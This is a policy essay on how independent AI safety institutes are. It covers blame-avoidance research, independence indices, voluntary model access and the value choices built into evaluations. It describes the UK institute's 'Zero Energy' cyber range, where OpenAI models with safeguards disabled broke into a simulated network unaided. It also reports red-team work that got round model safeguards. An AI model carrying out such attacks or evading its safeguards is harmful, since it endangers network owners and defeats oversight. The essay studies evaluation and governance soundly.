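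The most damaging objection, which Burnham shares, is that the concept of depoliticization may cover too much. He complains that loose uses of the word end in the "rather bland assertion that 'depoliticisation is everywhere'". If a minister sets up an agency, that is governmental depoliticization. If the minister says nothing about the subject, that may be the societal kind, and a speech calling technological change inevitable would be discursive. If a public row then breaks out, a scholar can call it repoliticization. With enough categories, no event could prove the theory wrong. Narrower claims can be proved wrong, and researchers have tested the claim that voters blame politicians less after those politicians delegate.

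### Do voters blame politicians less?

James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in Normaltown. Participants saw photographs of badly damaged streets and rated their quality at an average of 8.57 out of 100. They then read a note about who managed the repairs, with a different version randomly assigned to each group of 250. Finally, they rated how far the local politicians were to blame, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

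| What participants read | Average blame |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed repairs | 75.44 |
| Politicians managed them | 80.60 |
| A unit inside the local government managed them | 76.44 |
| A private company managed them under contract | 77.90 |

Delegating repairs to an internal unit lowered blame of politicians by 4.16 points compared with management by politicians (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 7.80). The effect is statistically significant but small, about a fifth of the standard deviation in people's answers. People who read nothing about who managed the repairs blamed politicians least, though not reliably less than those who read about the internal unit. Delegating would therefore have helped a councillor in Normaltown if voters would otherwise have seen the councillor in charge, but telling voters about the unit would not have helped if they had no idea who ran the repairs.

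James and colleagues concluded that politicians could reduce blame by delegating to their own managers but not by hiring a company, because the company's effect was not statistically significant. The evidence for that contrast is weak, since the two delegated arrangements differed by only 1.46 points, well within the margin of error. Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 participants in a Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea, and found that contracting out did reduce blame. The effects were typically weaker in East Asia.

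Even an advisory body with no real power may shield a minister from blame. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* reports an experiment in which participants judged people who could either bring about a bad outcome directly or pass the decision to an intermediary. Participants blamed these people significantly less when the decision went through an intermediary, even when the intermediary was effectively powerless to change the outcome. This result may not carry over to a real crisis, such as a cyberattack carried out with a newly released model. Journalists and opposition politicians would be asking who knew what, and the company that released the model would also be an obvious target for blame.

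Newspaper coverage of the euro crisis gives some idea of who gets blamed in a real crisis. In the year after May 2010, European governments lent money to indebted euro members mainly through rescue funds they controlled. Seven European newspapers carried 112 statements assigning blame for the bailouts, of which 62% blamed member states and 8% blamed the European Central Bank. The bank took on a much larger role after promising in July 2012 to do whatever was necessary to save the euro. Over the following year, 34% of 89 statements blamed member states and 43% blamed the bank.

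So the blame shifted, but there was about as much argument as before. Some of the shift was justified, since the bank was doing more of the rescuing and its critics were attacking what it did. Migration across the Mediterranean was different. When EU governments began to rely on the Libyan coast guard instead of their own border agency, Frontex, statements of blame in the same newspapers fell from 164 in one year to 59 in another, while the share aimed at member states hardly changed. That looks more like an issue leaving public debate, although the crisis had also eased by then.

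The findings support a modest version of the critics' claim. Delegation can reduce blame, but how much depends on what voters know and whether the agent looks independent. An institute inside a ministry should give less protection from blame than a central bank, at least once a crisis prompts people to find out who controls it.

### Who runs an independent agency?

Even a well-insulated agency needs a leader, and politicians usually choose that person. In 2016, the political scientist Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik analyzed more than 700 senior appointments to over 100 regulatory agencies in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. People with ties to a governing party were much more likely to be appointed at agencies with more formal independence than at those with less.

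The likely explanation is that ministers care more about who runs an agency when they cannot give it orders. They can correct the head of a department they fully control at any time, but the appointment is their one good chance to influence an independent agency. A party connection does not prove that an appointee takes instructions, however, and in small countries most people with relevant experience may know somebody in government. The figures show that politicians still take an interest in independent agencies, but they do not measure how often that interest changes a decision.

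Central banks can be closely tied to politics. Josef Tošovský led the Czech central bank, became the country's prime minister and then returned to the bank. In Ukraine in 2010, pressure from politicians led the central bank's governor, Volodymyr Stelmakh, to resign, and Serhiy Arbuzov replaced him. Politicians may also attack officials in public without removing them. During his first term, President Trump demanded lower interest rates and speculated about firing the chair of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve.

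Public quarrels of this kind fit poorly with a simple theory of blame avoidance. A president who complains about the central bank shifts the blame for high interest rates, but he also tells voters that someone could choose lower ones, which in Hay's terms makes the issue more political.

Such quarrels probably also affect how voters see the agency, which can keep its legal powers and still lose its standing as a neutral body with half the country. In a large survey experiment on the day of Trump's second inauguration, *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public* (Kuang, Weber and Xie, 2025) found that households' political alignment significantly shaped their views of the Federal Reserve's political leaning, independence and trustworthiness. Americans' support for the bank's independence rises when they learn that ending it would give the president more influence over interest rates,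 and falls among those who expect a president from their own party.

### Four tests for depoliticization

The scholars discussed here developed their ideas by writing about subjects such as interest rates, public spending, medicines and water, not AI safety institutes. Applying those ideas to the institutes requires criteria that a case can fail to meet. The four tests below combine ideas from this literature to provide such criteria, but none of the scholars proposed them as a set.

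To judge whether politicians transferred a contested decision, one has to name the decision and say who made it before and who makes it now. A decision is contested if informed people would still disagree about it after seeing the same evidence. Handing over a measurement counts only if something follows automatically from the result, such as a ban on any model that scores above a limit. Where politicians never held the decision, as with the release of AI models in Britain, the fair comparison is with a law or ministerial power that the government seriously considered and then dropped.

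The body given a decision is insulated from ministers if they cannot readily instruct it, overrule it, replace its head or cut its budget. The findings on party appointments and Roberts's failed reforms are reasons to check both the law and what happens in practice.

**Does someone present the choice as technical?** This happens when someone reports a value judgement as a finding, for example by calling a model "safe" without saying how much risk they were willing to accept and for whose benefit. A body with no formal power can do this, and so can a minister who hides behind such a body.

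**Did dispute or accountability shrink?** This also needs a comparison, either with the period before the change or with a realistic alternative. Dispute and accountability need separate answers. During the euro crisis, for example, people argued fiercely about the European Central Bank, but no electorate could vote its president out. For AI, the baseline is especially hard to establish because public interest in the subject has grown for reasons mostly unrelated to any institute.

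Some of the older cases come out as follows. The entries are judgements, and a specialist might dispute several of them.

| Case | Contested decision transferred? | Recipient insulated? | Presented as technical? | Dispute or accountability shrank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and interest rates | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Voters lost direct control, but the votes are public |
| British fiscal rules | No, ministers still decide | No | Yes | Unclear |
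| NICE and Herceptin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dispute did not |
| European Central Bank after July 2012 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Dispute did not, but no electorate could remove the bank's leaders |

A case that meets all four tests is depoliticization in the full sense that its critics fear. If a government transfers a decision to an insulated body but people still argue about the decision and can get answers, the government has delegated it without taking much out of politics. The fiscal rules are the reverse case, in which the minister has kept the decision but the language is technical. The remedy there is to make the minister defend the decision, since the problem has nothing to do with an agency's independence.

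## How independent are the AI safety institutes?

Researchers have tried to quantify only one of the four tests, insulation from politicians. They distinguish formal independence, which anyone can look up in an agency's statute, from actual independence, which depends on how politicians treat an agency that displeases them. The AI safety institutes have almost no formal independence. Their actual independence is harder to judge, partly because they rely on AI companies as well as ministers. They have no legal right to inspect a model before its release, so they need its developer's goodwill.

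### An index of formal independence

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 regulators in seventeen West European countries from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). Officials at the agencies filled in questionnaires about the agencies' written rules. The questions covered five equally weighted subjects: the agency's head, its management board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its regulatory powers.

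Each answer has a fixed score. An agency scores 1 if its head's term is longer than eight years, 0.6 if the term is five years, and 0 if there is no fixed term. It scores 0.75 if parliament and government choose the head together, and 0 if a single minister does. It scores 1 if it is funded by fees from the industry it regulates, and 0 if it is funded by government grants.

No regulator scored above 0.83 for independence, and the average was 0.41. Regulators of electricity and telecoms were about twice as independent as those for medicines, food and the environment, which fits Majone's argument about credible commitment in public utilities. About a fifth of the cases scored 0 because a ministry regulated the sector itself, without a separate authority.

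By that rule the British and American institutes both score 0. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of DSIT, meaning a section of the ministry. An executive agency, which is also part of a ministry but runs its own operations, is more independent of the minister. DSIT has been absorbing such agencies. It made Building Digital UK, which extends broadband coverage, a directorate in November 2025 and arranged to bring in the UK Space Agency on the same basis in April 2026. The US body is a unit of NIST and has no statute of its own.

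### The British and American institutes, item by item

A score of zero doesn't show where an institute might earn some credit, so the marks below are listed by question. Gilardi did not score the AI institutes. These marks are a new application of the published coding, and another coder might dispute some of them. The strict column gives no credit where the rules are unclear or don't address the question, and the generous column gives as much credit as the coding allows. The two bodies get the same marks because the index covers written rules, not events.

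| Subject | Position of the UK and US bodies | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head (6 questions) | No statutory term or protection from dismissal; the government appoints; no bar on other government posts; no legal requirement of independence | 0 | 0.09 |
| Board (6 questions) | No governing board | 0 | 0 |
| Government and parliament (4 questions) | No statute declares them independent; they answer fully to their department; no separate legal duty to report to the legislature | 0 | 0.25 |
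| Finances and organisation (4 questions) | Government money under government control; some say over structure and hiring | 0 | 0.25 |
| Regulatory powers (1 question) | Advice only | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **0.12** |

In the generous column, a head who serves at the appointer's discretion scores 0.2 for length of term, and having no specific rule on dismissal scores 0.33. Averaged over six questions, these give 0.09. Having no duty to report to parliament scores 1 on one of four questions. Shared control over internal structure and over staff scores 0.5 each.

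The mark for parliament looks perverse, because it rewards a body for not answering to elected representatives. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained to the UK AISI's director that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it requested in July. Being able to delay a reply to MPs is a kind of independence, but few people would deliberately give it to an agency.

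Hanretty and Koop, in *Shall the law set them free?*, found that this question did not measure the same thing as the rest of the index and dropped it. They also dropped the questions on who appoints the head and board, and they treat an agency's powers as separate from its independence. With those changes and still using equal weights, the generous score falls from 0.12 to about 0.09.

Better protection for the director would have a limited effect on the institute's independence. Suppose a statute gave the director a five-year term renewable once, required parliament and government to make the appointment jointly, allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, barred the director from other government posts and required the director to be independent. The score for the director would rise to 0.75, but the total would reach only 0.25 because the institute would still have no board,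 no money of its own and no powers.

Gilardi also found that formal independence tends to be greater in countries where governments often lose office to opponents with different preferences, until turnover is so frequent that the losers can expect to return quickly. The UK AISI doesn't fit this pattern. Rishi Sunak's government had long trailed in the polls when it founded the institute, eight months before losing a general election, yet it left the institute inside a ministry.

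### How much do written rules matter?

A low score would be less worrying if statutes had little effect on how politicians behave. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared written and actual independence at 16 West European regulators and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was less. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, report that the formal scores explained only 5% of the variation in actual independence.

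Sixteen agencies are too few, however, to establish whether formal independence affects actual independence. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.37 in actual independence for each point of formal independence, with a standard error of 0.43, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one.

Measuring political interference directly at all 87 agencies in Hanretty and Koop's data would be very difficult, so they collected the dates of service of 321 chief executives. They treated two things as signs of interference, a change of chief executive within six months of a change of government and high turnover in general. In Portugal, for example, the government declined to reappoint the head of the competition authority, Abel Mateus, after rows with ministers over aggressive action against former state-owned utilities. The measure can miss interference, because a chief executive may last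 for years by pleasing ministers, but Hanretty and Koop checked the longest-serving ones and found little sign of subservience.

They found that formal independence modestly increases actual independence, but that the strength of a country's rule of law matters much more. They estimated that for Greece's financial regulator to become as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator one of the strongest statutes in the sample. The effect of formal independence depends on the statistical model. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was close to zero (0.03), and the effect appears only after allowing for differences such as the rule of law and the number of parties whose consent a government needs.

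The two results can be reconciled, because a study of 16 agencies could easily miss a modest effect. They suggest that a statute would make an AI safety institute somewhat more independent, but that an institute without one could still work freely in a country where politicians respect such bodies. Maggetti found that older agencies tend to be more independent, which is a disadvantage for institutes that are at most three years old.

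### Independence from ministers in practice

The US body does very badly on the turnover measure. The average agency in Hanretty and Koop's sample changed its chief executive about once every five years, and the least stable one about every sixteen months. The US body lost two directors in 2026 alone, one of them dismissed within days of starting. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, its acting director is the head of NIST, and its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report calls the body an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, which is hard to reconcile with either the rules or the events.

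The British evidence is more mixed. The UK AISI's interim director early in 2026, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the *AI Security Institute* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which is a weak source, though the claim is plausible. Someone in both roles can bring findings to the Prime Minister quickly but may find it awkward to publish any that embarrass him. Ministers also decide what the institute is for. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a committee chair that he had announced its new name and described the security risks it would concentrate on.

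On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors warned the government that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Prime Minister Andy Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

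Officials afraid of ministers would probably not have written that. But the letter also helped Burnham, who was about to propose four international principles on AI. He cited the institute's advice as a reason for them and announced that the government would publish it. A harder test of independence would be a public finding that contradicted the government, for instance that a model in which ministers had invested heavily was unsafe.

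### Money, staff and other countries' arrangements

The US body receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the UK AISI's annual budget, implying a UK budget of roughly $80 million. The gap is likely to widen, since HM Treasury promised the UK AISI an additional £120 million in October 2026 (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The UK AISI also lists more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, which is more than the US body's annual allocation, though the UK AISI may not spend it all in one year.

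Institutes with more funding have more staff. Kore and Dhawan report in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that the UK institute had more than 30 technical researchers by mid-2024, while ABC News describes the US body as tiny and reports staff departures.

A large budget protects an institute from companies more than from ministers. Gilardi and Maggetti count an adequate budget as a sign of independence from the regulated industry. In AI, testers with their own specialists and computers have less need to accept a developer's account of its model. But a Chancellor who can add £120 million to an institute's budget can also withdraw it. Many established regulators face the same risk. Commbox's *Being an Independent Regulator* summarises a survey in which 88% of regulators had annual budgets, which make it easier for a government to apply pressure.

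Other countries have chosen different legal forms. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body with its own legal identity that the economy ministry supervises. Singapore gave the job to its Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, so the testers work for a university rather than a minister, although the government pays for much of the work. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the country's institute a basis in law but leaves the science minister to run it. A statute can make an institute harder to abolish without making it more independent.

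None of these arrangements turned an institute into a regulator. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a comparison of the first institutes, which found that they had very little regulatory authority and that this may be why they avoided much of the usual bureaucracy. The comparison set the EU AI Office apart because it has a law to enforce.

### Did the US institute need permission from Congress?

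In autumn 2024 leading AI companies asked Congress to establish the US institute in law. Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump administration, argued in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* that Congress should refuse. He wrote that Congress had never created the institute or appropriated money for it. He said the administration had diverted $10 million to it from a fund for modernising government technology, and that the institute also appeared to be benefiting from $337 million that Congress had meant for rural broadband.

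Winfree also saw a classic case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. Winfree argued that the companies were asking for a regulator of their own choosing and would use it to hold back smaller competitors.

The usual reply is that the institute only advised. It could not fine a company, demand a document or stop a release, so it was not a regulator. Its parent, NIST, also had some authority to do the work, because Congress told it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to develop voluntary standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI. A department can ordinarily form a new team to carry out its existing duties.

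That answers the charge that the government had created an unlawful regulator, but not the complaint about money. Congress controls federal spending, and even a body that only gives advice can spend funds that Congress intended for something else, so the complaint about the $10 million is serious. The larger figure is hard to believe, because Winfree wrote only that the institute "appears" to benefit from it, and two years later the body was operating on $10 million a year.

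The argument about capture is weaker for a body without powers, because a company gains little by controlling a tester that cannot restrain its rivals. The company could still benefit, since the institute's tests may become the basis of later rules and the company can advertise that the government has examined its model. Winfree's evidence is also mixed. One complaint was that the institute employed Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, who had estimated a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves most humans dead. Someone with that opinion is unlikely to serve companies racing to build more powerful models, unless one thinks that such fears help established companies win rules that keep newcomers out.

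Critics of the institute had reason to be uneasy because Congress had not passed a statute agreeing to its aims or setting limits on it. Supporters had reason to be uneasy too, since the lack of a statute meant that any later administration could rename the institute, redirect it or replace its director without asking Congress.

### Access on the companies' terms

Safety regulators in other industries seldom need a company's permission to test its products. As ABC News explains, the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. It can buy the cars from a dealer, but an AI model isn't on sale before its release, so a tester who wants to examine it at that stage has to ask the developer.

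Kore and Dhawan recount that in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised Sunak that the British government would get such access. But in May 2024 a House of Commons committee expressed "major concern" that the UK AISI could not get access to developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. That August NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under which the US institute would receive major new models before and after their release. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to test the models and reduce risks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since agreed research partnerships with the UK AISI.

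These agreements are voluntary on both sides of the Atlantic. Neither institute has a general power to compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and neither can block a release. A company can therefore stop cooperating, or bargain over how early the testers see a model, how long they have and whether they may test it with its safeguards switched off. Iyer notes that institutes have some leverage over unwilling companies because they are government bodies. A company that refused a test might invite the legislation it wants to avoid, so this leverage depends on how strong the threat of legislation is.

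Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords exchange from June 2026 about Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos. One peer said the UK AISI had found ways round their safeguards before launch, including weaknesses that might let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted Parliament to let the institute delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

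The exchange shows that the institute could find and report the weaknesses, but Anthropic decided whether they mattered enough to delay the release. It does not prove that the release was a mistake.

Other British authorities have powers over AI, but mainly once people are using a product. In the House of Commons in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister listed existing rules on AI at the point of use, new powers over chatbots and some voluntary requirements. The MP Anneliese Dodds replied that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. A minister has also told a parliamentary committee, in evidence on the UK Parliament website, that the institute coordinates with the communications regulator, Ofcom. The institute's findings may therefore reach a regulator with legal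 powers, though probably too late to affect a release.

Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that a regulator with little independence from politicians should be fairly independent of industry, because "an agency cannot be a servant of two masters". The AI institutes may be an exception. They depend on ministers for their money and remit and on companies for access to models, and ministers and companies can want the same thing. For example, a government that hopes to attract investment from AI companies has its own reasons to avoid a public quarrel with them.

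Burnham has proposed that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies' laboratories. Working there would give testers a much better view than they get from a few weeks with a finished model, but it would also bring them into daily contact with the people they are checking. Gilardi and Maggetti treat frequent contact as a warning sign. The experts would also need a right to publish. In the same committee session, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its safety work.

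### Gifts and job offers

The companies do not appear to fund the UK AISI directly, but they are helping to equip a sister organisation, the new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The Treasury has promised the lab £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Gilardi's index gives its highest mark to an agency funded by industry, because ministers cannot cut off its money. That makes sense for a compulsory levy, which a company must pay even to a regulator it dislikes, but a company can decide not to renew a gift such as these credits.

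Recruitment makes the institutes dependent on AI companies in a subtler way. The people best able to test frontier models have often worked for a company that builds them. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and the UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, from Google DeepMind. Former employees know how developers work and where to look for weaknesses, so a rule against hiring them would make the testing worse. Kore and Dhawan report that frontier companies pay substantially more than the institutes, which have to appeal to candidates' sense of public service instead.

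The difference in pay matters most when people leave, because an official who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it now, even if nobody mentions a job. British MPs have already objected to one such move by someone close to the institute. A House of Commons committee letter described "a clear conflict of interest" in Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. More than half of the regulators in the survey that Commbox summarises placed no restrictions on where professional staff had worked before or could work afterwards. An institute could impose a waiting period on staff who move to a developer, but specialists would then have to accept worse job prospects when they leave, as well as lower pay.

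## Which political choices are made inside a technical evaluation?

Even an institute with all the money, staff and legal protection it wanted would have to decide what to test, how hard to try and what to tell the public. These decisions depend partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be and who would suffer from it, so two competent and honest teams could decide differently. The UK AISI made several such decisions in its test of three OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026.

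### The Zero Energy test

The test took place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company network, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute then built harder ranges, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders had planted a weak path for the model to find in earlier ranges, but did not plant one in Zero Energy.

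| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models worked without human help. They ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

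The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) seems right to conclude that the result shows a big jump in ability, but does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

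### Which harms count, and whose misuse?

The institute made the first value judgement before anyone built the network, when it chose to spend five months on attacks against organisations rather than on, for example, whether a model helps a stalker follow a former partner. Ministers had already narrowed the choice by removing bias from the institute's remit in 2025. There are good reasons to put network attacks first, because a single attack can hurt many people and a tester can see whether it worked. But the second reason favours harms that are easy to measure, which may not be the ones people most want to prevent.

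Developers make the same choice when they set out which dangers they will track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what earlier tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 on the basis of these criteria and said it would deal with political manipulation by other means, such as its usage rules. A slow loss of trust in elections would probably fail the last criterion, even if it mattered greatly to voters.

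OpenAI covers different risks and sets different thresholds where the law requires it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, includes harmful manipulation and counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. That financial threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the company's own framework, and no experiment could show which of the two is correct.

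Testers also have to decide what kind of attacker to assume. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons concerns novices with basic technical training, while part of its "Critical" threshold concerns experts. In Zero Energy, the safeguards were off and nobody was defending, so it best represents an attacker who has stolen the model or found a reliable way around its safeguards, and who can work unnoticed for 15 hours. Testers worried about teenagers with ordinary subscriptions would have kept the safeguards on.

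### Baseline, effort and publication

How much a model adds to a danger depends on what people could do without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an amateur has a 5% chance of completing some attack with the tools of 2021, 20% with the AI models already on sale and 22% with a new one. The new model adds 17 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools and 2 compared with the models already on sale. If the baseline is the models already on sale, every company can truthfully say that its own release changed little, while the total danger keeps rising.

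OpenAI uses both baselines. It compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to what the tools of 2021 offered, but when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly admit the change and remain more protective than the rival.

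The effort testers make matters because a model may fail a test only when asked badly. Specialists call the work of getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it better tools or more time, elicitation. The AI Security Institute says it disables developers' filters to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since somebody may later find a better method. But testers have to stop at some point, and how long they should continue depends on how much they would regret missing a capability.

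Even counting successes involves a choice of confidence level. If the 12 runs were independent, 12 successes rule out a true success rate below 78% at the usual 95% confidence level, or below 68% at the stricter 99% level. The difference hardly matters when a model succeeds every time, but with 5 successes in 12, the choice of level could determine whether the testers reported that a model "reliably" breaks into networks. In Zero Energy, the more important choice was how difficult to make the network, because that largely determined which models would pass.

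Somebody also has to choose what to publish and when. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and press reports led with those figures, although the median run took almost three times as long. The fastest run is the better guide to the worst case, while the median better reflects a typical one. The institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it about a week later, and the public saw the results on 1 December. Publishing earlier would have let outsiders debate the release before it happened, but it might also have alerted attackers before defenders were ready.

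### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have a general argument that such choices cannot be purely technical, and Richard Rudner gave the classic version in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This is called the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one goes beyond the evidence.

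Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her cases is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours, and others who later examined the same slides counted different numbers. Some slides were borderline. A pathologist who calls borderline cases tumours is more likely to raise a false alarm, and one who calls them harmless is more likely to miss a danger. The data therefore contain a value judgement before anyone draws a conclusion from them.

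Zero Energy fits this description. The institute removed the safeguards and the defenders, which made it less likely to overlook a dangerous ability but made readers more likely to overestimate the immediate danger. This trade-off is a sensible preference for a security body, but a company that loses sales because of an alarming headline might not share it.

In her later work, Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to replace that evidence. For example, a tester who disliked OpenAI could not properly report 12 successes if there had been 6.

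### One test result, two decisions

A simple rule shows how much can depend on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of restricting a model that is in fact safe, and M the cost of releasing one that is in fact dangerous. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of pM and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Restriction is the better choice when

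pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F/(F + M).

Suppose the testers and everybody else agree that p is 5%, and set F at 1:

| F : M | Restrict if p exceeds | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of restriction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.95 | Release |
| 1 : 99 | 1% | 4.95 | 0.95 | Restrict |

Two ministers could accept every figure in the same report and still make opposite decisions if they disagreed about how much worse a cyberattack would be than a lost or delayed product.

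F and M also fall on different people. F includes the company's lost revenue and the work security staff would have done with the model to find and repair flaws. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that its member companies have to weigh defenders' interests when they choose safeguards. M falls largely on people who have never used the model. If a company bore all of F but only 9 of the 99 units of M, with victims bearing the other 90, and it considered only its own losses, it would restrict the model above 10%. Counting everyone's losses would lower that threshold to 1%. Liability and damage to its reputation would move the company's threshold closer to 1%.

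A third option in practice is to release the model with safeguards. In the second row of the table, suppose that safeguards reduce usefulness by 0.3 and leave a tenth of the harm. The expected cost is then 0.3 + 0.05 × 9.9, or about 0.8, which is lower than for either alternative. If the safeguards leave a fifth of the harm, the expected cost is about 1.3, and restriction is better again. So the decision can depend on how well the safeguards work, which Zero Energy could not measure because the institute had switched them off.

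The rule oversimplifies the problem because it treats danger as either present or absent and requires a known value for M. When M is much larger than F, the line is roughly F divided by M, so if two estimates of the damage from an unprecedented attack differ a hundredfold, the resulting lines also differ about a hundredfold.

### Who decided that the models were "Critical"?

OpenAI classifies its models by its own categories. In cybersecurity, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

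On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. This was a decision about the burden of proof. OpenAI acted because it lacked proof that the model was not dangerous, instead of waiting for proof that it was. In terms of the rule above, it behaved as if M were much larger than F.

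Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "Critical" rating and announced that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used automatic filters and monitoring, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The remaining 8.5% doesn't show how often an attack would succeed, because filters might stop requests that the model failed to refuse, and an attacker can try many times. Judging these safeguards sufficient required a decision about how much risk to accept, which OpenAI made itself.

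The *Preparedness Framework* leaves decisions about acceptable risk to OpenAI's staff, leadership and board, none of whom answer to voters. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the tests and makes a recommendation, using "holistic judgment" as well as scores set in advance. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The chief executive, or a designee, accepts any remaining risk and decides on release. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it.

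The UK AISI's report came three months after OpenAI had rated the first Astra model. The institute measured what the models could do but did not set the threshold or approve the release. However, it said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were "Critical". This goes a little beyond measurement, because it requires judging whether a simulated network without defenders is good enough evidence about "hardened targets". It also lends a public body's authority to a threshold that a company set, and a reader could easily mistake "Critical" for an official category.

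### Can experts leave the weighing to politicians?

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, wanted scientists to say openly where their knowledge ends. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he used the term "trans-science" for questions that people can ask in scientific language but science cannot answer. In his best-known example, researchers would need about eight billion mice to detect, with 95% confidence, the expected increase in mutations from a very low dose of radiation. The chance that GPT-6.2 Astra will contribute to a disastrous cyberattack next year is a similar question, because testers cannot repeat next year, as they can a test on a cyber range, to see how often such an attack occurs.

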